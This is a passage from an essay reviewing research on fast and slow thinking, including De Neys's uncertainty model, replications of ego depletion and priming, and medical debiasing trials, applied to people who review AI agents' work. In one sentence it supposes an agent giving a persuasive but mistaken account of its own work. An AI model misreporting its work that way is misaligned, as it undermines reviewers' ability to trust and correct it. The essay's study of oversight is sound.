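Meyer and Frederick (2023) reassessed the evidence for intuitive solutions and remain unconvinced that most correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem come intuitively. Other commentators distinguish producing an answer from choosing it. People thinking fast might think of both 10 cents and 5 cents but always choose 10, in which case they would need deliberation to choose 5, the correct answer. The two-response results also count against this strict version, because people did choose the correct answer under pressure, but the results are consistent with a tendency to choose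 10.

### The switching problem

Any theory with a fast and a slow kind of thinking has to explain what makes people start thinking slowly. De Neys argues that the traditional theory can't, because it assumes that only slow thinking can produce the right answer to a problem with a tempting wrong one. He calls this assumption exclusivity. If it holds, fast thinking produces nothing that conflicts with the wrong answer, so nothing prompts the person to think further. For example, if an agent's flawed plan looks fine to a reviewer at a glance, only analysis would reveal the flaw, and the reviewer has no reason to start analyzing.

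Theorists have proposed several explanations of what triggers slow thinking. In the most common one, slow thinking monitors the fast answers and overrides them when its own answer differs. But slow thinking must already be running to have produced that answer. In a variant, it monitors in a low-effort mode. If that mode can produce an answer for comparison, finding the right answer wasn't demanding in the first place, and if it can't, there is nothing to compare with the fast answer. Adding a third system to compare the other two doesn't solve the problem either, because the comparison can't happen until slow thinking has produced an answer.

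Another proposal is that both kinds of thinking always run in parallel. People then need no mechanism for switching between them, but they waste effort on every easy question. They must also either wait for the slow answer each time, which loses the advantage of fast thinking, or respond before they know whether the two answers agree.

The last option is that people deliberate only when no answer comes to mind or when something external prompts them to. De Neys considers this coherent but incomplete, since some people do solve these problems without help. If it were true, it would strengthen the case for friction in oversight, because only an external prompt could make a reviewer question an answer that already looked right.

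In the unimodel, which doesn't divide thinking into two kinds, people still have to decide when an easy rule is good enough and when to look for a harder one.

### Competing intuitions

De Neys solves the problem by dropping exclusivity. If fast thinking can produce both the tempting answer and the right one, the conflict between them can start deliberation, and nobody needs to deliberate in order to detect it. He gives each intuition a strength between 0 and 1, which depends mainly on how well practice has established it. Uncertainty is then

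*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|

where *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the two strengths. Deliberation starts when *U* rises above a threshold. The strengths below are invented, and the threshold is set at 0.6 for illustration.

| Situation | *I*₁ | *I*₂ | *U* | Deliberation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong intuition, weak rival | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | No |
| Two strong rivals | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Yes |
| One strong intuition, no rival | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | No |
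| No intuition at all | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | Yes |

The same quantity determines when people stop deliberating. Suppose someone has two strong competing answers, and deliberation reduces the strength of the second from 0.7 to 0.3. Uncertainty drops to 0.5, which is below the threshold, and the person returns to fast thinking. Deliberation can also raise uncertainty, for instance when someone looks for an argument for the leading answer and finds none.

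This process does not guarantee a correct result. De Neys notes that people often deliberate to justify an intuition they already have. If they find a plausible argument for the wrong answer, their uncertainty falls and they stop deliberating. A reviewer who pauses over an agent's proposal and then reads the agent's explanation could easily do the same.

Some evidence supports the account. People who give the tempting wrong answer tend to take longer and feel less confident than on a matching problem where intuition and logic agree, as if they had noticed something wrong. This also happens under time pressure and mental load, although a few studies have failed to find it. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports that in the 2017 experiments, people who were less confident in a first answer spent longer reconsidering it and were more likely to change it. These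 are correlations, but the account predicts them.

The first row of the table is the discouraging case for oversight. Fluent output may give reviewers a strong intuition that nothing is wrong, and those who don't know the subject have at most a weak competing intuition. On this account, they get little internal warning. Experts get more because they have practised the intuitions that conflict with a bad answer. The warning is therefore least reliable for the reviewers who most need it. This also explains why De Neys recommends research on training that strengthens correct intuitions directly.

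De Neys presents the formula as a starting point for research, and it is not yet a sound basis for a reviewer-monitoring tool. It gives the same uncertainty, *U* = 1, to two very weak intuitions (both 0.1) and two very strong ones (both 0.9). He suggests that one might multiply by the strengths, so that *U* = (1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|) × *I*₁ × *I*₂, which gives the weak pair 0.01 and the strong pair 0.81. But with this change, *U* is zero when no answer comes to mind, because both strengths are zero, and the model no longer predicts that people will deliberate.

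### Objections to the uncertainty account

More than thirty commentaries accompany De Neys's article. Rakefet Ackerman and Kinga Morsanyi, who study how people monitor their own thinking, object that the model would leave people thinking forever about a problem they can't resolve. They prefer an account in which people compare their confidence with a target that falls over time. In this account, people also limit how long they will spend on a problem, after which they may say "I don't know" or ask for help. De Neys discusses the downsides of continued thought but has not built them into the formula.

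This objection matters for review work. If the desired level of confidence falls with time, a reviewer who finally approves a difficult change may be no surer of it than at the start, and may just be willing to accept less confidence. An interface with no "I can't tell" button removes one sensible way to stop. Ackerman and Morsanyi add that feelings of confidence depend on cues that can mislead, so a person may be certain for bad reasons.

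George Ainslie's commentary questions whether people switch between two systems. Ainslie shares Keren and Schul's view that speed and effort vary by degree, and adds that people learn when to use a shortcut as they learn any other choice, from its rewards. When learning to read, people come to recognize letters automatically, then words, then phrases. They pause when something looks wrong, but no particular pause marks a move from one system to another. On this view, a reviewer whose quick approvals never have bad consequences will learn to approve quickly. An oversight designer could address this without a two-system theory, for example by telling reviewers when they have missed an error.

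Jonathan Baron accepts the two-way division for most laboratory tasks but notes that real deliberation often has many steps, each with its own decision to continue or stop. He suggests that people differ in how much doubt they tolerate, and that some reach unjustified confidence too soon, either by trusting their intuition or by bolstering the conclusion they first favoured. Some other commentators object to the evidence, arguing that problems built to trick people reveal little about how people reason when nothing interferes. Others defend exclusivity in particular fields, such as research on how people work out what others believe.

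Despite the objections, De Neys is right that a theory in which only slow thinking can find the right answer has no good explanation of what makes people start to think slowly. His own proposal is less secure, and it gives designers no reason to assume that a reviewer will reliably notice when a case needs more thought.

### One network for fast and slow choices

Reasoning puzzles show which answers people give, but reveal less about how they reach them. Dewey had suggested studying this by fitting competing models to data. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, did this for choices between two shares.

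On each of 60 trials, people saw what four experts predicted for each of two stocks, along with each expert's past record. In the paper's example, the experts had been right 80, 70, 65 and 55 times out of 100. Experts 1 and 2 disagree, so that each favours a different stock, while Experts 3 and 4 expect both stocks to do well. There are several ways to choose:

- **Take-the-best** follows Expert 1, whose record is the best.
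- **Equal weights**, another name for tallying, gives a tie, because each stock has three favourable forecasts.
- **Weighted adding** weights each expert by how far their record exceeds a coin toss. Expert 1's 0.30 beats Expert 2's 0.20.

A choice counts as rational here if it follows Bayes' rule. If the experts' errors are independent, Expert 1's record gives odds of 4 to 1 for one stock and Expert 2's gives 7 to 3 for the other. The combined odds are 12 to 7 in favour of Expert 1's stock, a probability of about 63%.

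The fourth candidate is a parallel constraint satisfaction network, a model in which all the evidence acts at once and settles into the most coherent overall picture. It works as follows:

1. Every expert and every stock is a node with an activation between −1 and 1. A separate source feeds each expert node with the weight (*v* − 0.5)^*P*, where *v* is the expert's record and *P* sets how strongly good records count. With *P* = 1 the top two experts weigh 0.30 and 0.20. With *P* = 2 they weigh 0.09 and 0.04, so Expert 1 counts more than twice as much.
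2. A favourable forecast links an expert to a stock with a weight of 0.01, and an unfavourable one with −0.01. A link of −0.20 joins the two stocks, so that when one gains, the other loses.
3. In each round, a node's input is the sum of its neighbours' activations, each multiplied by the weight of the link. The node keeps 90% of its old activation, and its input then moves it up towards 1 or down towards −1.
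4. Links work in both directions. As Expert 1's stock pulls ahead, it strengthens the node for Expert 1 and weakens the node for Expert 2.
5. The rounds continue until the network has almost stopped changing. The more active stock is the predicted choice, the gap between the two stocks predicts confidence, and the number of rounds predicts how long the person will take.

The feedback in step 4 reduces the influence of evidence that conflicts with the emerging choice. People also tend to re-evaluate evidence this way while they decide.

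Forst and Glöckner randomly assigned participants either to decide intuitively, spontaneously and as quickly as possible, or to decide consciously and reflectively and take their time. They repeated the instruction after every 20 choices but set no deadline. The final sample was 128 people, who rated their confidence after each choice. Most of the models usually predict the same choice of stock, so choices alone could not show which model fit a person best. The researchers therefore matched each person to a model using choices, decision times and confidence together.

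| | Intuitive instructions (67 people) | Deliberate instructions (61 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 5.6 seconds | 9.2 seconds |
| Choices that met the rational standard | 87% | 91% |
| People best described by the network | 63% | 54% |
| People best described by weighted adding | 24% | 33% |
| People best described by a simpler rule | 13% | 13% |

People told to deliberate took longer, felt that they had decided more consciously, and chose better, with a medium effect size of 0.50. The network matched 95% of their choices, against 91% in the intuitive group, and also predicted their decision times and confidence more closely. It should have described them less well if they had switched to a different, step-by-step kind of thinking. Both groups decided faster when the evidence clearly favoured one stock, as the network predicts. A person who adds up every forecast in turn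 should need the same time whether or not the forecasts agree.

The comparison of strategies is the weakest part of the case. More people in the deliberate group fitted weighted adding, as a dual-process theory predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant. Forst and Glöckner had chosen a sample large enough to detect a medium-sized shift, but they could have missed a small one. When they tested the models on choices not used to fit them, the network's share rose to 74% of the intuitive group and 66% of the deliberate group, and the difference was again not significant.

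*Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026), a follow-up from the University of Cologne, compares people with different habits of thought. Each of its 249 participants made 250 choices of a similar kind and 16 choices between risky options. People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test chose more rationally, but the same type of network best described both high and low scorers. High scorers seemed to apply it more consistently. The test partly measures numeracy and general ability, so the comparison doesn't isolate a tendency to reflect.

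In both studies, all the evidence was on the screen and relevant, and no tempting wrong answer came to mind first. Dual-process theorists mostly make their claims about problems that do prompt a tempting wrong answer, such as the bat-and-ball problem.

### Models of the two-response test

Purcell, Beucler and colleagues (2025), including De Neys, fitted race models to problems that do contain a trap in *Computational models of dual system reasoning*. They presented preliminary results at a conference. In race models, evidence for the logical answer and evidence for the tempting one build up separately, and the first to reach a boundary determines the response. The simplest of the six versions used identical settings for the first and final answers. Others let settings change between the two answers, such as how fast evidence builds up or how strongly one answer inhibits the other. A third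 group tied these changes to the person's initial confidence.

The simplest model fit about 70% of people best. A minority were better fit by a model in which confidence in the first answer set the boundary for the final answer, which is consistent with the idea that doubt makes people demand more evidence. Purcell and colleagues were still checking whether their method could recover known settings from simulated data. Their scoring also penalizes each extra setting, so the simpler model could score better even if there is a small, real difference between fast and slow answers.

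A dual-process diffusion model includes both a quick heuristic process and a deliberative one. In a diffusion model, noisy evidence drifts towards one of two boundaries, and the person answers when it reaches one. The dual-process version predicts that errors will be faster than right answers when the two processes conflict, because the quick process then leads to the error. When they agree, the quick process leads to the right answer, so errors should be slower.

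Ludwig, Ahrens and Achtziger (2020), in *Errors, fast and slow*, tested this on 95 people with problems about probability. As predicted, errors were slower than right answers when the processes agreed (*d* = 0.38), and right answers came faster when the processes agreed than when they conflicted (*d* = 0.50). But when the processes conflicted, errors were only slightly faster than right answers, and the difference was not statistically significant (*d* = 0.21). This third prediction was the most useful for telling the theories apart. A single network also takes longer over conflicting evidence, but fast errors would be expected if a quick process sometimes produces an answer before a slower one has finished. Earlier experiments with quicker decisions, which Ludwig and colleagues review, did find the full pattern, so the two-process model remains a serious candidate.

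### What a good fit can prove

When one model fits both fast and slow decisions, it shows that one mechanism is enough to produce the behavior. This refutes the claim that people who deliberate over a task like the stock choices must be following explicit rules one step at a time. It doesn't show that the brain uses that mechanism, because a different model might produce the same choices, decision times and confidence. Researchers can only rank the models they have thought to include, and Forst and Glöckner say that their results don't establish identical processes for intuition and deliberation in general. Other tasks, such as working through a proof or tracing a bug across several files, may require steps that no single round of settling can supply.

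Oversight designers can leave this question open, because slower decisions can be better even if there is only one process. A simple model of accumulating evidence shows why. Suppose that a reviewer takes in one clue at a time, that each clue independently points to the right verdict with probability *p*, and that the reviewer decides once one verdict leads by *k* clues. The chance of a right verdict is

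1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

A more cautious reviewer is one with a larger *k*. Nothing else about the process changes.

| Lead required (*k*) | Average number of clues | Right if 60% of clues are sound | Right if 40% of clues are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | about 8 | 77% | 23% |
| 5 | about 19 | 88% | 12% |

When the clues are mostly sound, caution raises accuracy from 60% to 88% but requires the reviewer to read about 19 times as much. Forst and Glöckner note that a change of threshold like this could explain why their deliberate group was slower and more accurate, although they did not find the difference in confidence that usually accompanies such a change. When the clues are mostly misleading, the same caution makes the reviewer less accurate. This is the situation of someone reading an agent's persuasive but mistaken account of its own work, who would benefit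 more from an independent test result than from ten more minutes with the account.

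## Large replications of ego depletion and priming

Ego depletion is the best-known version of the claim that the capacity for slow thinking runs down with use. If so, a reviewer who has scrutinized forty proposals has less of that capacity left for the forty-first. Behavioral priming, the claim that subtle cues change people's behavior without their noticing, became equally famous as evidence of how much System 1 does without people's awareness. Large replications have since undermined much of the original evidence for both, although a 2025 study has partly restored support for ego depletion.

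### The original experiments on ego depletion

The social psychologist Roy Baumeister proposed the theory of ego depletion in the 1990s. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, he recalls noticing in other people's research that self-control seemed to get worse with continued use. Sailors watching sonar screens for enemy submarines lost concentration even though their lives depended on it. People who tried to diet and give up smoking at the same time did badly at both. He concluded that self-control draws on a limited supply of energy.

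Lin, Saunders and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Effort Manipulations Reduce Response Caution*, describe one of the first tests, from 1998. Some participants had to eat radishes instead of chocolates, while others could eat the chocolates. Both groups then worked on puzzles that had no solution, and the radish group showed less self-control. Most later experiments used the same two-task design:

1. Researchers randomly assign people to a first task that demands self-control or to an easier one.
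2. Everyone then does the same second task, which also demands self-control but is otherwise unrelated.
3. If the first group does worse on the second task, the researchers attribute the difference to depletion.

The tasks differ because the theory holds that all self-control draws on one resource. If people only got worse at the task they had just been doing, boredom could explain the decline.

A 2010 meta-analysis pooled the results of 198 published tests and put the average ego depletion effect at *d* = 0.62. Later meta-analyses tried to correct for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. They suggested that the effect might not exist, but other researchers doubted the correction methods.

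Sample size was part of the problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about 15.7/*d*² people in each group. That is 41 people for an effect of 0.62 and about 1,570 for an effect of 0.10. An experiment with 40 people per group is adequate if the first estimate is right. If the true effect is 0.10, the experiment will usually miss it, and any significant result will greatly exaggerate its size.

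### Three replications with short tasks

*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, by Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, reported the first large test in 2016. In 23 laboratories, 2,141 people did a harder or an easier version of a letter-crossing task, then a task that required them to ignore misleading information. The effect was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15, which is compatible with no effect or a small one but not with anything near 0.62. According to Discover's *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?*, 22 of the 23 laboratories had predicted at least a small effect.

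The two sides still disagree about who chose the tasks. Hagger and Chatzisarantis said they relied on Baumeister's recommendation. Baumeister says the pair turned down every procedure he suggested because they wanted something quick that a computcould administer. He says he then passed on a colleague's suggestion without knowing anything about the task, and the team ran a stripped-down version of it. But if all self-control draws on one resource, the theory should not depend on a particular pair of tasks.

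In *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect*, Dang, Barker and colleagues used a different pair of tasks, which had produced an effect of 0.48 in a single earlier experiment. The first was a Stroop task, in which people had to name the color of a word's letters, such as "red" when the word "blue" appeared in red. One group saw 256 words, three-quarters of them in a mismatched color, and the other group saw only matching ones. In the second task, people had to identify a letter that appeared for a tenth of a second on one side of the screen, just after a flash on the other side drew their eye. Across 12 laboratories and 1,775 people, the effect on errors was 0.10, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.19. It was statistically significant overall, but only one laboratory found a significant difference in errors on its own.

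The largest replication came from researchers who could hardly be accused of wanting the theory to fail. Kathleen Vohs had joined Baumeister in criticizing the 2016 test. For Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, specialists in depletion proposed the tasks and the participating laboratories rated them. Each of the 36 laboratories then used one of two procedures:

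- **Letter-crossing.** People crossed out every "e" on a page for up to seven minutes. On a second page, for up to eight minutes, one group carried on in the same way while the other had to follow a new rule that depended on nearby vowels. Everyone then traced figures without lifting the pen, and could stop at any time. Two of the three figures were impossible.
- **Writing.** People wrote about a recent trip for five minutes. One group could not use any word containing the letters A or N. Everyone then estimated quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

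Across 3,531 people, the effect was 0.06 and not significant. The data were about four times as likely under no effect as under an effect of around 0.30. The tracing task showed a small sign of depletion, with the depleted group giving up after 16.4 minutes on average and the other group after 16.9.

This study's one serious weakness is that the preregistered rules excluded 30% of participants, far more than the researchers expected. When they included everyone, the effect rose to 0.08 and became statistically significant, although a Bayesian analysis of the full sample favored neither hypothesis. Depletion also seemed larger among people who said the first task had tired them.

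Baumeister responds to such results by arguing that hundreds of published experiments show significant depletion and almost none show the reverse, whereas chance would produce errors in both directions. But selective publication would keep the errors in one direction out of print. Vohs and colleagues had to report every laboratory's result. In 13 of the 36 laboratories, people did slightly better after the harder task, and only one laboratory found significant depletion.

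### The 2025 result

Dang and colleagues had already argued in 2021 that first tasks of under ten minutes were too weak. Such tasks might exhaust some people but be a useful warm-up for others. If so, the depletion effect should grow as the first task gets longer.

*Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested that prediction on 2,078 people in 14 samples, some in laboratories and some online. The first task was a demanding 30-to-40-minute version of the one with the flash and the letter. The second was a go/no-go task, in which people respond to most signals but must hold back on a few. The effect was between 0.31 and 0.35, and it varied across samples no more than chance would produce. The data were more than 700 times as likely if depletion was real as if it was not.

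The last column of the table shows each effect as the chance that a randomly chosen person from the depleted group does worse than one from the comparison group. The calculation assumes that scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

| Study | First task | People | *d* | Chance of doing worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues (2016) | Short | 2,141 | 0.04 | 51% |
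| Dang and colleagues (2021) | Short | 1,775 | 0.10 | 53% |
| Vohs and colleagues (2021) | 5 to 15 minutes | 3,531 | 0.06 | 52% |
| Dang and colleagues (2025) | 30 to 40 minutes | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 | 59% to 60% |

An effect of this size is useful in a psychology experiment and might matter in a workplace where people make thousands of decisions a day. But it is only about half the original estimate, even though the first task was far longer than usual.

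### Depletion or ordinary fatigue

Baumeister says the new study means that "the case should be settled". Among the multi-laboratory tests, he counts two complete successes, including the new study, and two partial successes. He calls ego depletion perhaps the best-replicated finding in social psychology. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review published before the new result, described the effect's replicability as well established.

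Michael Inzlicht, who took part in two of the earlier replications and has worked with Dang, finds the new evidence equally convincing but draws a different conclusion. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he argues that Dang's team produced mental fatigue, which psychologists have studied for more than a century. The original theory made the more surprising claim that a few minutes of resisting a cookie would use up a special resource for self-control, and nothing in the new study supports that. More than 1,000 studies of depletion now exist. In Inzlicht's view, most of them used methods too weak to trust, so researchers need to retest their claims about prejudice, impulse buying and other topics from scratch.

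Inzlicht has the stronger argument, partly because Baumeister now concedes most of it. Baumeister calls depletion "a kind of fatigue" and blames the 2016 failure on cutting short the tiring part. He also says that most failed replications didn't create the depleted state, and so never tested the theory. But participants in the writing procedure rated the restricted version as much harder and more effortful than the free one, a difference of *d* = 3.09, and their later performance differed by 0.01. The theory therefore failed a fair test, unless depletion requires people to be tired as well as to exert effort, in which case it has become a theory of fatigue.

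The two psychologists still differ on why tired people do worse. Inzlicht favors accounts in which people become less willing, rather than less able, to make an effort. Baumeister originally suggested that people ran out of fuel, but he revised his theory after finding that depleted people performed well again when offered a good incentive. He now thinks they conserve energy, and that making the extra effort leaves them even more depleted afterwards. The physical basis of this energy is also uncertain. The 2024 review links it to glucose, but *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards* notes that meta-analyses have cast doubt on that link.

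Breaks make sense under either explanation, and the 2025 study strengthens the case for them by showing that people do worse after long, demanding work. Both men also point to studies of clinicians late in their shifts. Which explanation is right matters more for other remedies. If tired reviewers are unwilling to make an effort, higher stakes or more interesting work could restore their performance. If they are running low on some mental resource, incentives would only postpone the decline.

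The results also bear on the objection that friction will wear reviewers out by making them think hard about each case. Five to fifteen minutes of demanding work had little or no measurable effect on what people did next. A ten-second question is therefore unlikely to worsen the next decision, though an afternoon of such questions might.

### How tired people respond

Lin and colleagues ran four preregistered studies, with 686 participants in total, on what changes after people have worked hard. On one day, each person kept separate counts of large and small squares that appeared one after another. The task took 5 to 20 minutes, depending on the study, and became harder whenever the person got an answer right. On another day, they watched a five-minute wildlife video. Both sessions ended with a Stroop task.

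After the hard task, people took in information at the same speed and were no worse at suppressing the wrong response, but they answered based on less evidence. In diffusion-model terms, the decision boundary was closer and the drift rate was unchanged. This fits Inzlicht's account, in which people can still do the work but are less inclined to. The comparison isn't perfect, since in three of the four studies the hard task also lasted longer than the video.

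Requiring less evidence before deciding can make a reviewer much less accurate. In the simple model of a reviewer who weighs clues, 60% of which are correct, reducing the required lead from five clues to three lowers accuracy from 88% to 77%. A tired reviewer could therefore understand each clue as well as before and still approve more bad work.

*Extended Cognitive Load Induces Fast Neural Responses Leading to Commission Errors* (Taddeini, Avvenuti et al., 2025) used much longer sessions. Twenty-five adults spent two 45-minute blocks on tasks such as keeping a straight face during funny clips and giving deliberately false answers to easy questions. On another day they did undemanding versions of the same tasks. Before and after the tasks, they watched the letters X and Y alternate once a second and had to press a button for each letter unless it repeated the previous one, which happened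 10% of the time.

After the demanding blocks, people pressed more often when they should have held back. Some of their responses had become extremely fast, and brain recordings lacked the usual signs of processing before those responses. After the easy blocks, people missed more of the letters that called for a press, which Taddeini and colleagues attribute to lower engagement.

Approving an agent's requests has a similar structure, with many routine approvals and an occasional request that the reviewer should refuse. If the pattern carries over, hard review work makes people approve too readily and dull review work makes them miss things, so moving someone from a demanding queue to a tedious one would trade one kind of error for another. But this was a small study of button presses at one per second, and judging a request takes longer and requires knowledge. The researchers note that rest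 or sleep typically reverses fatigue, which a schedule of breaks also depends on, but their experiment doesn't show how long a break should be.

One recent preregistered experiment, *Self-Control Following Prior Exertion* (Mlynski, Roth and colleagues, 2025), found no decline in performance after difficult tasks. Half of the 172 participants did a series of difficult tasks, while the other half watched videos and did an easy task. Everyone then did a Stroop task, and half of each group could earn up to €4 for their performance. Participants' own reports and blood pressure both showed that the difficult tasks took more effort. But all four groups performed about equally well on the Stroop task, and only the money affected how hard they tried.

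This counts against the idea that effort reliably leaves people worse at whatever comes next. But with only about 43 people in each group, it can't overturn the 2025 multi-laboratory result. A comparison between two groups of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.6 or larger, and Dang's team found an effect just over half that size.

### Behavioral priming as evidence for System 1

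In "The Associative Machine", a chapter of *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman describes System 1 as a network of linked ideas. He first explains that people who have just seen a word think of related words more easily. He then makes a much bolder claim, that events people aren't aware of can also prime their actions and emotions.

The main example is an experiment by John Bargh and colleagues. Students made sentences out of scrambled words, and for one group many of the sentences included words associated with old age, such as "Florida", "forgetful" and "wrinkle". When the students then walked down a corridor to another room, those who had seen the old-age words walked more slowly, and none of them reported noticing a theme. In other studies that Kahneman cites, people helped others less after seeing reminders of money, and paid more into an honesty box for milk when a poster of staring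 eyes hung above it.

These studies appealed to dual-process theorists because they seemed to show System 1 working on its own, with a cue activating an idea and the idea triggering a behavior without the person's awareness. Kahneman told readers that "disbelief is not an option".

In 2012, soon after the book came out, Doyen and colleagues repeated the walking experiment and did not find the effect. A few months later, Kahneman warned Bargh in an open email that he saw "a train wreck looming" for priming research, though he still called himself a believer. The chapter also describes a study in which people found cartoons funnier when a pencil held in the mouth forced them to smile. Seventeen laboratories repeated that study, and none found a significant result.

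Schimmack, Heene and Kesavan (2017), in *Reconstruction of a Train Wreck*, then examined the chapter's evidence as a whole. They estimated the power of each study, which is the probability that it would produce a significant result if the effect were real and as large as reported. The median across 31 studies was 57%, so about 18 of them should have been significant, but all 31 were. If the studies were independent and each had 57% power, the chance of all 31 being significant would be 0.57³¹, or about one in 37 million.

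They summarized the problem with an index that subtracts the excess of successes from the power. The success rate of 100% exceeded the power of 57% by 43 percentage points, which leaves a score of 57 − 43 = 14. A score below 50 suggests that the researchers needed luck to get their results. Of the 12 articles, 11 scored below 50. The exception was a 1980 study in which people who nodded while listening to a message agreed with it more than people who shook their heads.

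The calculation proves that somebody selected the results, but it doesn't show who did. Researchers may have left failed studies unpublished, journals may have rejected them, or Kahneman may have picked the studies that made the best stories. The calculation also doesn't prove that any single effect is false. A related method estimated a replication rate of 14%, with an uncertainty range that extended above 50%.

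Kahneman replied on the blog that published the analysis, and Retraction Watch reported in *I placed too much faith in underpowered studies* that he had confirmed the comment was genuine. He accepted that the evidence for the chapter's ideas was significantly weaker than he had believed. He also acknowledged the irony that his first paper with Amos Tversky, in 1971, had warned against trusting small samples. But he was "still attached to every study" and hoped to see each one repeated with a large sample. His concession covers one chapter on priming, and the book's account of problems such as the bat and ball rests on different experiments.

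### Meta-analyses of priming

Priming still has defenders, who rely mainly on meta-analyses. In *On Priming Action*, Weingarten, Chen and colleagues combined 133 studies in which people saw words related to an action or a goal. They found an average effect on behavior of 0.33 to 0.35, depending on the method, and judged that publication bias had inflated it only slightly. In *Priming Behavior*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023) covered 351 studies and compared words that name an action, such as "go", with words that don't, such as "church". They concluded that behavioral priming is robust. The two teams share a senior author, Dolores Albarracín.

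Replicability-Index, the blog where Schimmack and colleagues published their analysis, rejects that conclusion. Its post *Priming MAY Work* (2026) objects that meta-analyses can still count old studies whose methods made false positives easy to produce, because those studies remain in the literature. The blog's *Priming* (2026) adds that if the effect is robust, its defenders should demonstrate it in the laboratory. Kahneman had similarly written in his reply that unpublished failures undermine meta-analysis as a way of accumulating evidence.

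The history of ego depletion supports the critics. A meta-analysis of published depletion studies gave an effect of 0.62, but preregistered replications of short tasks gave 0.04 to 0.10. The average priming effect of 0.33 comes from a literature with similar problems and could shrink in the same way. Some priming effects may well be real, particularly when the cue relates to something the person already wants to do, but the meta-analyses can't establish which ones.

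None of this counts against the priming of words and meanings, which psychologists regard as well established. For example, people recognize the word "nurse" slightly faster after reading "doctor". A researcher can measure this effect over hundreds of trials with the same person, whereas each student in Bargh's experiment walked down the corridor once. A difference of milliseconds in how quickly a related word comes to mind is also far more modest than a change in behavior. It supports the idea that memory is associative, but it doesn't show that a stray word can alter how somebody walks, votes or treats a stranger.

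### Consequences for the other assumptions

The failed priming replications remove a popular illustration of the claim that there are two distinct kinds of thinking, but the claim's more careful defenders never relied on priming. Evans and Stanovich base the distinction on working memory and on reasoning experiments such as those on belief bias. The failed replications don't favor the unimodel either, since Kruglanski and Gigerenzer also hold that people can follow a rule without being aware of it.

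These replications matter more for the assumption that an outside prompt can make someone deliberate. A designer might hope that a picture of watching eyes, or the word "careful" in the corner of the screen, will make reviewers more vigilant without their noticing. That design depends on behavioral priming, for which the evidence is poor. An interface that openly asks reviewers to write down their own answer first doesn't depend on priming.

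Neither literature tests whether deliberation corrects intuition. In the Stroop and go/no-go tasks, people know the correct rule from the start and only have to keep applying it. But someone who answers "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem, or approves a plausible but faulty piece of code, has to discover that there is an error. The watermelon-seed task was the closest the large depletion studies came to testing judgment, because no formula gives the answer and careful thought should help. Five minutes of writing without the letters A and N made almost no difference to performance on that task. The 2025 study did tire people out, but it measured only whether they could hold back a response.

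## Trials of debiasing and cognitive forcing in medicine and training

Doctors were using dual-process theory to prevent errors long before designers applied it to people who supervise AI. Their trials provide direct evidence on two of the five assumptions: that slow thinking corrects the errors of fast thinking, and that an outside prompt can make people think slowly. Psychologists and educators have run similar trials with students. They call the methods debiasing, a term that covers training, instructions and tools meant to reduce systematic errors of judgment.

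### Croskerry's case for cognitive forcing

Emergency doctors look after several patients at once, with little time and incomplete information. Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, report that up to one in five of the specialty's diagnoses may be wrong. Emergency doctors tend to think of a likely diagnosis very early. According to dual-process theory, a wrong diagnosis goes uncorrected because it came to mind quickly and nobody stopped to question it.

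The emergency physician Pat Croskerry built a teaching programme on that explanation. *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003) attributed most diagnostic errors in emergency departments to errors of thinking, which everyone makes but which are highly preventable. His remedy was metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Clinicians would learn which biases tend to arise in which situations, watch for them and deliberately counter them. For example, a doctor who has found one fracture on an X-ray tends to stop looking, a bias known as search satisficing. A doctor trained in cognitive forcing would deliberately look for a second injury.

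Croskerry used cognitive forcing to mean a mental habit that clinicians must recognize when to use. Designers of AI interfaces later turned the idea into cognitive forcing functions, which are imposed by software. The software can control when they occur, so users don't have to recognize when they are needed.

People often conflate three remedies: teaching people about biases, telling them to slow down, and changing the task to require a step they might otherwise skip. In medicine, changing the task has the best support, though the results conflict. There is very little support for telling doctors to slow down. Teaching them about biases has failed in most medical trials, but students who get plenty of practice and feedback improve, at least on tests that resemble the training.

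### Telling doctors to slow down

Pelaccia and colleagues find no gain in accuracy in the experiments that encouraged doctors to take more time. If slow thinking corrects errors, accuracy should have improved. In one recent study, residents (doctors in specialist training) and senior staff viewed heart tracings and chest X-rays for 0.175 to 1 second and judged whether they were normal. They were right about 70% to 83% of the time, and longer views helped only a little. A second study allowed 1 to 20 seconds for a diagnosis. With more time, people detected slightly more disease but also raised more false alarms, so overall accuracy was nearly constant between 5 and 20 seconds.

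Pelaccia and colleagues also note that quick diagnoses are more often right than slow ones, but this is weaker evidence because easy cases take less time. Extreme time pressure does seem to harm accuracy. Novices made more errors when experimenters kept telling them they were falling behind, although anxiety may have been partly responsible.

Researchers at McMaster University in Canada tested whether reconsidering a diagnosis improves it. They asked 47 residents to diagnose 16 written cases quickly, then told them to reconsider the evidence carefully and either keep or change each diagnosis. Half of the residents could reread the whole case, while the others saw only the patient's main complaint and photograph.

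The residents changed 60 of 745 diagnoses (8%), and the number of fully correct diagnoses rose from 309 to 322. The diagnoses they changed had originally scored an average of 0.64 out of 2, against 1.25 for those they kept, so they had some sense of where they had gone wrong. But they left 130 of the 158 completely wrong diagnoses unchanged. Residents who could reread the whole case changed more answers, but they were no more accurate.

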